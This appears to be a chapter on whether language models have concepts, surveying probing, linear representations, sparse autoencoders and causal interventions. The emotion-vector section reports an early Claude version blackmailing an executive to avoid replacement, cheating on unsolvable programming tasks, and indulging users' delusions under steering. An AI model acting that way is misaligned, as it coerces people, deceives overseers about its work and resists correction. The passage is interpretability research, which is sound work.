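To compare a model's DOG with a person's, researchers would have to test inferences between whole thoughts, including what follows from "Rex is a dog", what it follows from, and what it rules out. They would also need to combine premises, since adding one can undo an inference. "Rex is a dog" supports "Rex can bark", but not if we add that Rex was born without a voice. Some premises should be ones that nobody believes, such as that all dogs are robots from Mars, because a concept's role includes what a thinker would infer if they believed them.

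On Harman's theory, the test would also have to cover perception and action, such as recognising a dog and keeping away from one that growls. A text-only model would score zero on these items, and researchers would need a theory to decide in advance how much these and all the other items count. A researcher who gives every inference equal weight has in effect chosen a form of holism, while one who counts only inferences such as "dogs are animals" has disagreed with Quine.

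We should apply the same test to people, because they don't agree perfectly with each other either. Suppose that two adults typically agree on 85 of 100 inferences about dogs, an adult and a four-year-old on 60, and an adult and a model on 80. We say that the four-year-old has the concept DOG. Anyone who denies that the model shares it would then have to argue from *which* 20 inferences differ, or from how the model arrives at the other 80, because a difference in role alone doesn't stop us from crediting the four-year-old with the concept.

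## What probes and linear representations show

A model and a person can agree on 80 of 100 inferences about dogs and still arrive at them in different ways. To find out how the model does it, researchers have to look at its activations and work out what, if anything, they represent. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

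- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Suppose BERT, an early language model, is used to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That can be true only if some of its states carry information about parts of speech, affect its output, and can be wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets the same three conditions. Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation and intends them to suit both conceptual role and teleosemantic theories.

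A probe tests only whether a model's internal state carries certain information. On a role-based theory, carrying that information is necessary for having a concept, but not sufficient. It is necessary because a state that is the same whether a word is a noun or a verb can't have effects that depend on the difference.

### How to train and test a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish the noun in "the stamp is torn" from the verb in "they stamp the letters". We would proceed as follows:

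1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled the nouns and verbs.
2. Run the model on the sentences and save each word's activation at one layer. The model's weights stay as they are.
3. Set some of the sentences aside for testing.
4. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations in the remaining sentences.
5. Measure how well it predicts the labels in the test sentences.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

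P(noun) = σ(w·h + b),

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ turns any number into a probability. If h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the probe gives "noun" a probability of about 0.82. The penalty is about 0.2 if the word is a noun and about 1.7 if it is a verb. Training adjusts w and b to make the average penalty as small as possible.

Harding connects this penalty to the mutual information between the activations and the property Z:

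I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activation. A probe's expected penalty can't be lower than H(Z|h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. For example, if nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about the label. A bad probe sets no maximum, because a better one might extract more.

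However, the sentence itself also carries this information, since people can tell a word's part of speech by reading it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Probing should therefore test whether the information is in a form that the rest of the model could easily use. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers and suggests using only linear ones, because there is some evidence that models read their own activations linearly. Like a linear probe, a neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can pick up a linearly encoded property in one step.

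### Separating the probe from the model

Most words are nearly always the same part of speech. A probe could therefore get a high score by recognising each word and remembering its usual label, even if the model had done nothing to work out the grammar of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how well a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label in every context. "Stamp" might count as an adverb wherever it appears, for instance. Since these labels follow no rule, a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

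selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table shows some of their results as percentages. A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, so it has more capacity to memorise than a linear probe.

| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
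| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The 1,000-unit probe is the most accurate, but it learned random labels nearly as well as real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer, but the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels is larger on the second, perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

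*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. The table supports this doubt, since the same kind of linear probe memorised better from one layer than from the other. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot then gets a worse score.

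The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the way to check a probe, but the control has to match the suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real probes scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

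A selective probe for nouns shows that the distinction between nouns and verbs is available to later layers, but not that any layer responds to it or that the model has the concept NOUN.

### Concepts as directions

When a linear probe succeeds, its weights define a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the property being present. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. In the 2022 formulation that made the phrase popular, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea is older, though. In 2013 researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. But how well such regularities hold varies a lot with the test. *A Survey on the Linear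 Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of analogies in one collection and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent *all* features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent *some* features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, while the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim, and whether they are claiming that the information is present or that the model uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which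 differ in what counts as the same representation.

*What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (Veitch 2023) explains that researchers had used "linear" for three things: parallel differences between word vectors, a property that a linear probe can read, and a vector that changes a property when added to an activation. It isn't obvious that a property that is linear in one sense should be linear in the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) connects the three senses using counterfactual pairs, pairs of outputs that differ in only one respect. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for gender, and so are "roi" and "reine" in French. Gender has a linear representation if the differences within all such pairs point in the same direction.

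At its last layer, a model has one vector λ for the context and one vector γ(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

ln [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ·[γ(queen) − γ(king)].

If the difference in brackets is αg, where g is the shared gender direction and α is a positive number, the right-hand side is αλ·g. A linear probe with g as its weights therefore measures how strongly the model favours the female word. If α = 2 and λ·g = 0.5, "queen" is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "king". Adding a vector v with v·g = 1 to the context vector raises this ratio to e³ ≈ 20. The choice between English and French stays the same only if v·f = 0, where f is the direction from English to French.

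Two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one doesn't affect the distribution of the other, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. Gender and language are causally separable, but the model's output doesn't determine the angle between their directions, so they needn't be at right angles. Suppose the gender direction is g = (1, 0) and the language direction is f = (1, 1), which are 45° apart. If we replace every word vector (a, b) with (a − b, b) and every context vector (c, d) with (c, c + d), each product of a context and a word stays the same, since (a − b)c + b(c + d) = ac + bd, so no probability changes. But g is still (1, 0) and f is now (0, 1), so they are 90° apart. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states in general form that the vectors can be changed in this way without changing the model's output.

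Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different way of multiplying vectors, the causal inner product, on which causally separable concepts are at right angles. Their main candidate is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) describes how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary. If ⟨g, f⟩ = 0, then the vector Cov(γ)⁻¹g changes gender without affecting language, so one can calculate the vector that changes a property from the direction that measures it.

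For a role theorist, the formalisation improves on similarity scores because it defines a direction by its connection to what the model would output. A gender direction that works for both royalty and ordinary people also looks reusable, as a constituent of thought should be. But the direction is connected only to choices between words at the last layer, and this connection is a small part of a conceptual role. Veitch also notes that the "concepts" in this framework are distinctions that researchers can state and that they need not have any special status for the model.

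The framework has other limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no pair of single tokens like "king" and "queen", and that one pair can fit several concepts. The right angles are also weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are typically almost at right angles, since the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016.

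### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2. They ran 39,585 place names through the model, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the probes reached an R² of 0.911 on names held out of training, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.864 for places in the United States, 0.359 for places in New York City, 0.835 for the years in which historical figures died, and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Non-linear probes were hardly any better.

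Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probes might be supplying geographical information that the model lacked. If a model stored only which country each place was in, a probe could learn to assign a latitude of 46 degrees to places in France and 40 to places in Spain. This would produce a fairly good map, though it would put Lille and Marseille at the same latitude. To test for this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the proportion of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving out the country raised this proportion from 7.1 to 16.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random predictions. The probes tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has real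 coordinates, since it might instead store regions that cross borders, such as the Mediterranean. Leaving out a whole century made almost no difference to how well the probes predicted dates of death.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites recent work showing that statistical regularities in the training data can produce geometry similar to these maps, as one might expect if people often mention nearby places together. On a role-based theory, a state's content depends on what the state does and not on how it arose, so this origin isn't an objection. Lee and colleagues note that the theory of linear representations applies to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody knows why.

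The maps show that relations such as "north of" are available for many pairs of places at once, so they are better evidence of a conceptual role than a single direction would be. But someone with the concept NORTH can also use it, for example to conclude that Lille is probably colder than Marseille. The probes don't show that Llama 2 uses its map for any such inference. Gurnee and Tegmark did find individual neurons whose weights closely matched the probes' directions, which suggests that parts of the model read or write this information.

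### Circles and spokes

Some features need more than one direction. Days of the week, for example, fit a circle better than a line, because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and found circles of days and months, in calendar order, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

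Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split because they are two separate numbers. The coordinates of a point on a circle can't be split this way, because they satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y. Engels and colleagues still consider circles linear in a broader sense, since each one lies in a plane within the space of activations.

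They also found that phrases such as "early morning" moved the activation for a day slightly towards the day before, which suggested that points between two days might represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving an activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction that tracked the time of day shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

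When a prompt expressed doubt about which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it towards the other day. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. This fits the concepts, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. The result also shows that a neat shape drawn through a model's activations can include points that have no role in the model.

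Someone with the concept MONDAY knows the order of the days, so the circle supports attributing part of the concept's role to the model. It is less certain whether the model uses the circle to calculate. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did, but Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a Llama model arranged cyclic concepts in a circle and worked out the answers another way.

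### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers use probes and autoencoders to look for patterns across many neurons because they had long thought single neurons were too confusing to study. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than features stores unrelated features in overlapping sets of neurons.

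In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's explanation that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on flaws in InceptionV1's design that later networks don't have, and thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. According to inneratom-ai's summary in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), Cammarata claims that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job if we count positive and negative activations separately.

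Other results support the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, most of which have something to do with the fact.

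Critics doubt that this makes whole models easy to understand. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost as good. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

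Conceptual role semantics doesn't require a concept to be a single neuron, so whichever side is right, that wouldn't settle whether models have concepts. If Cammarata is right, though, it will be much easier to trace which states lead to which others, and so to identify their roles. A neuron can also be easy to describe without being a concept. Shone and Dunlap found one in Llama 3.1 8B whose role concerns the name "John" rather than the things the name refers to. It makes the word "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

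### When a probe finds nothing

Researchers trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but a probe reached 99 per cent when the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Lee and colleagues point out that the result depended on the choice of feature. The black and white labels alone might have suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board. A model may divide up its subject matter differently from us, so a failed probe for one of our categories may mean only that we chose the wrong category.

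A failed *linear* probe is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept. Lee and colleagues report that a linear map can often take a model from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive, even though models have learned both relations well. The relations with linear maps tend to be those whose terms often occur together in the training data. The missing linear maps are a problem for the strong linear representation hypothesis, but not for the claim that the model has a concept such as COMPANY, because a conceptual role doesn't have to be linear.

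A complete absence of information would be much more serious. If a model's activations were the same for "dog" and "cat" at every layer and in every context, nothing later in the model could respond to the difference, so the model couldn't have distinct internal roles for DOG and CAT. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because it may have missed a difference. If linear and non-linear probes with plenty of data failed at every layer, and the model also confused dogs with cats in its answers, we would have good reason to deny that it had both concepts. We would also have a counterexample to Piantadosi and Hill's claim that training on text recovers conceptual roles.

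If the model answered correctly even though the probes failed, the most likely explanation is that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Anyone who thinks concepts are abilities could still accept the answers as evidence that the model has the concept while the researchers kept looking.

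## What causal interventions show

On a role-based theory, a state's content depends on what causes it and what it causes. A probe gives evidence only about the causes, and behaviour alone can't show which internal states produced it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines Maha, who is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. If she comes home with them, she may have used a map, tried every street until she found the school, or turned right at every corner, which happens to lead there. She could also have a good map and still come home without them because a road was closed.

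Suppose we had secretly redrawn Maha's map so that the school appeared two streets further north. If she then drove two streets too far, we could conclude that she was using the map. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way. They run it on a text, change an activation partway through, and compare the output with that of a normal run.

Yetman proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in conditions. The effect of an intervention also has to match what the state is supposed to represent. If researchers remove information about parts of speech, the model should get worse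 at telling nouns from verbs. If it only starts confusing dogs with horses, the state wasn't representing parts of speech in that task.

Yetman leaves open whether such representations are concepts. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't require that a representation can be wrong, on the grounds that someone who consistently misreads an accurate map will reliably get lost. This example is a good reason not to equate accuracy with success, but it doesn't show that a representation can lack a standard of accuracy. The misread map is still accurate, and it would be inaccurate if it put the school in the river.

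### Erasing, patching and steering

Let h be an activation and g a unit vector that a probe has linked to some property. The table shows three ways to change h and the result of each when h = (2, 1) and g = (1, 0).

| Method | New activation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | h − (h·g)g | (0, 1) |
| Patching from a run with activation s = (−3, 5) | h + [(s − h)·g]g | (−3, 1) |
| Steering with strength α = 4 | h + αg | (6, 1) |

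Erasing information from a model's activations tests whether the model needs it. In a 2022 study that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Patching copies in a value from the model's run on another text, to test whether that value makes the model behave as it would for the other text. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the activations. It is the easiest method to apply, but it is also the easiest to overdo, because the new value can fall outside its normal range.

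All three methods need a direction to work on, and researchers can't train a probe for a property they haven't thought of. Sparse autoencoders propose directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, the vectors d₁, d₂ and so on form the dictionary, and the weights f₁, f₂ and so on are never negative and mostly zero. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

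|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term measures the error in the approximation. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the autoencoder for using many dictionary vectors at once. Suppose that b is zero and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could build the activation (3, 4) from 3 of the first vector and 4 of the second, for a total weight of 7, or from 5 of the third vector alone. Both are exact, but the penalty is lower for the single vector. Researchers then read the texts that activate each vector most strongly and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The label is a hypothesis about the feature's content, which an intervention can test.

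### One effect or a common state

An intervention that changes one answer is weak evidence of a concept. Suppose a network completes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Paris". All three answers may depend on one internal state, or the network may have memorised each answer separately. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. But changing a shared state should change all three answers, whereas changing one memorised answer should affect only one sentence.

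In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies used this difference to define tacit knowledge, which falls between having an explicit rule and merely behaving as the rule describes. A system has it only under three constraints:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one internal factor helps to cause them all.
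- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs for those transitions share a property that engages this factor.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail the constraint of syntactic structure, because their pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that the patterns only need to be close enough to engage the same process. That seems right, but closeness doesn't guarantee that they will. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" are also close, and the two words shouldn't lead to the same conclusions.

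Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to change single facts. An edit made for one sentence usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This is more impressive than carrying over to paraphrases, because the model had to combine the new fact with something else it had learned about Berlin. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

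Passing Davies's test isn't enough for having a concept. As Budding notes, a speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it. The knowledge helps the speaker form sentences and may do nothing else. Having a concept also requires the common state to combine with many other states and contribute to different kinds of conclusions.

### Board states in Othello-GPT

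In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of games of Othello. It saw only lists of moves, such as "E6, B3", and never the rules or a board. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98 per cent of its moves on test games from the full range were still legal, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised sequences.

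Linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can detect whether a square is "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues flipped a square from one to the other in the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

The rules of Othello make this a demanding test. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one the player already has. Suppose the player has a piece on C4, the opponent has pieces on D4, E4 and E5, and every other square is empty. The player can move to F4, which traps D4 and E4, but not to E6, because the player has no piece on the other side of E5 and E4. If E4 is flipped to the player, F4 no longer traps anything, but E6 becomes legal because it traps E5. If the model follows the altered board, changing its state for E4 should make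 F4 less likely and E6 more likely. A state that only encouraged the move to F4 couldn't produce both effects. This is good evidence that both effects depend on a common state, and that this state combines with others, since the effect of flipping E4 depends on the squares around it.

The model doesn't always rely on its board state, however. Late in a game, nearly every empty square is a legal move, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model often computes its move before it has finished computing the board state. Other researchers, whom Millière and Buckner cite, conclude that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large set of local rules that sometimes conflict. Many local rules could still use the same board state, so this conclusion doesn't count against a common state. A more serious problem for attributing concepts to the model is that the board states help with only one task.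 Nobody has evidence that the model uses them even to simulate future moves, and it can't use them for anything besides Othello.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading chatbot, and found millions of features. The most famous is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding. Templeton and colleagues tested whether it was specific to that bridge or responded to bridges or famous landmarks in general. Other bridges and San Francisco sights sometimes activated it weakly, but it reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

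The researchers then held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude, which usually said it had no physical form when asked about it, now replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and towers. Claude also normally named physics as the most interesting science, but it chose neuroscience when the researchers raised a feature for brain sciences.

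This work gives better evidence about the feature's causes than about its effects. Very different descriptions and images activate the feature, as one would expect of a concept. But raising it mainly made Claude bring every subject back to the bridge. Nobody with the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE is disposed to conclude that they are the bridge, so this behaviour isn't part of the concept's role in people. Beckmann and Queloz rightly call the feature a causal lever, but something can be a causal lever without being a concept. A better test would be to replace the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge while the model answers questions about the bridge's city, its colour and the water under it. If all the answers changed to fit the Brooklyn Bridge, the feature would have the right kind of effects for a concept.

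### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic later made a swap of this sort in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They asked whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the answer to similar sentences.

They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's neurons with 30 million sparse features, and traced how these features influenced one another on this text. They sorted the most important features by hand into groups, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". The tracing suggested that "Dallas" activates "Texas", and that "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Because the replacement model is only an approximation, they tested this path in Claude itself.

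Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Claude wrote the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals. They also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they put these into the Dallas run in place of the Texas features, Claude wrote "Sacramento".

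The swap is much closer to what a conceptual role theorist needs. California combined with "capital", which the researchers had left alone, to produce the answer that follows from both, rather than just making Claude talk about California. Some replacements that weren't American states also worked but needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less well into the path that Claude uses for states.

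There are several reasons for caution. Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut from the question to the answer operates alongside the two-step path. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. Their interventions also guarantee some of the predicted effects on other features, so they rely mostly on changes in what Claude writes.

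Changing the place in one kind of sentence also doesn't show whether other inferences about Texas use the same internal state. A researcher could test this by pairing four descriptions of Texas (the state containing Dallas, the state containing Houston, the state containing El Paso, and the Lone Star State) with four questions (its capital, its postal abbreviation, its largest city, and the sea or ocean it borders), which gives 16 combinations. Each time, the researcher would insert the California features from the Oakland sentence into the model in the same way.

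| What the model has | Answers that should change to suit California |
|---|---|
| One state for Texas that all 16 answers depend on | 16 |
| A separate state for each question | 4 |
| A separate memory for each sentence | 1 |

Some answers should stay the same, such as the first letter of "Dallas". Sixteen successes would be strong evidence that the model has a reusable constituent that plays much of the role of the concept TEXAS.

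### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of effects. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. To get the emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over those stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in the model's activations on unemotional text.

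The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, though the user still sounded cheerful. When a user wrote that they were *not* feeling some emotion, that emotion's vector was active in early layers, but its activation fell almost to zero in later ones.

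Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, then turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. They added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over a rival half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent of the time with "hostile".

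The same vectors also affected behaviour other than preferences. In one scenario, Claude plays an AI system that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model was used because the finished model recognises such scenarios as tests too easily for the experiment to work. This early version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0. In programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, Claude cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they increased it. The "loving" vector made it more likely to go along with users' delusions.

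These results show that one state has many effects, which is part of what Davies requires. But a common cause of many effects need not be a concept. Coffee, for example, changes how people work, drive and argue. For the state to count as the concept DESPERATION, its effects must also follow from that concept's content. Someone who has the concept can think that a neighbour is desperate and conclude that she may accept a bad loan, without feeling desperate or taking out a loan. When Sofroniew and colleagues add "desperate", Claude behaves as a desperate person might. They call this a functional emotion and say that it doesn't imply any subjective experience. As evidence about a conceptual role, it mostly concerns how the state affects the model's own choices, and less what the model would infer about other people.

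The study also found two sets of emotion vectors, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other person in the conversation. The sets have similar internal structure, and neither is specific to Claude or the user. But for each emotion, the two vectors are nearly at right angles, so the model may not have a single state that it uses whenever desperation comes up. A researcher could look for one by adding each desperation vector in turn while the model reads about the neighbour, then asking it what she might do, what would help her, and whether she is likely to be calm. If both vectors led to the same conclusions, the model might still have a common state at a later stage of processing.

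### Finding a wrong value and correcting it

Interventions can also help show that a state misrepresents something. Millière and Buckner describe a procedure for doing this with subject–verb agreement. Suppose a model continues "The letter with the stamps" with "are", although the subject, "letter", is singular. The model may have represented the subject as plural, perhaps because of "stamps", or it may have represented it correctly and made the error later.

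The first step is to train a probe for the subject's number on other sentences and apply it here. Let the probe's direction g have length 1, and let a positive value of h·g mean PLURAL and a negative one SINGULAR. If h·g = 1.5, the probe reads PLURAL, so the internal value is wrong in the same way as the output. The researcher then corrects it:

h′ = h − 3g.

Now h′·g = 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the probe reads SINGULAR. Anything the model encodes at right angles to g stays the same. If the model then writes "is", that is some evidence that the wrong value caused the mistake. If it still writes "are", the mistake probably has another source, or the model stores a second copy of the information elsewhere.

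The correction could also work for the wrong reason, since pushing an activation far enough towards SINGULAR might produce "is" after almost any subject. The researcher should therefore keep the change within the range that ordinary sentences produce, and compare errors where the probe reads PLURAL with errors where it already reads SINGULAR. If misrepresentation caused only the first kind, a small correction should repair many more of those. Under Harding's control condition, probes for other properties, such as whether "stamps" is plural, should also give the same readings after the correction as before.

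The procedure presupposes that a state has a standard of correctness and can't show that it has one. The standard has to come from somewhere else, such as the function the state acquired in training. Given a standard, the procedure can distinguish a model that has a false value from one that has the right value but fails to use it. Researchers could apply it to the Dallas sentence too. If a model answered "Sacramento", they could check whether the California features were active, replace them with the Texas features, and see whether the answer became "Austin".

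### When interventions mislead

The simplest way an intervention can mislead is by putting the model into a state it would never reach by itself, for example by setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the strength of their interventions as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. The blackmail rates above used a strength of 0.05, but the preference experiment used 0.5, so we should be more careful about treating the changed preferences as part of the vectors' normal role. Larger amounts also sometimes had a different kind of effect. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot made Claude expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

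An intervention on a state can also leave the output unchanged even though the state matters. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at once. Preventing only one wouldn't have saved it. Neural networks often have several routes to the same answer, so researchers may need to block each route separately and then all of them together.

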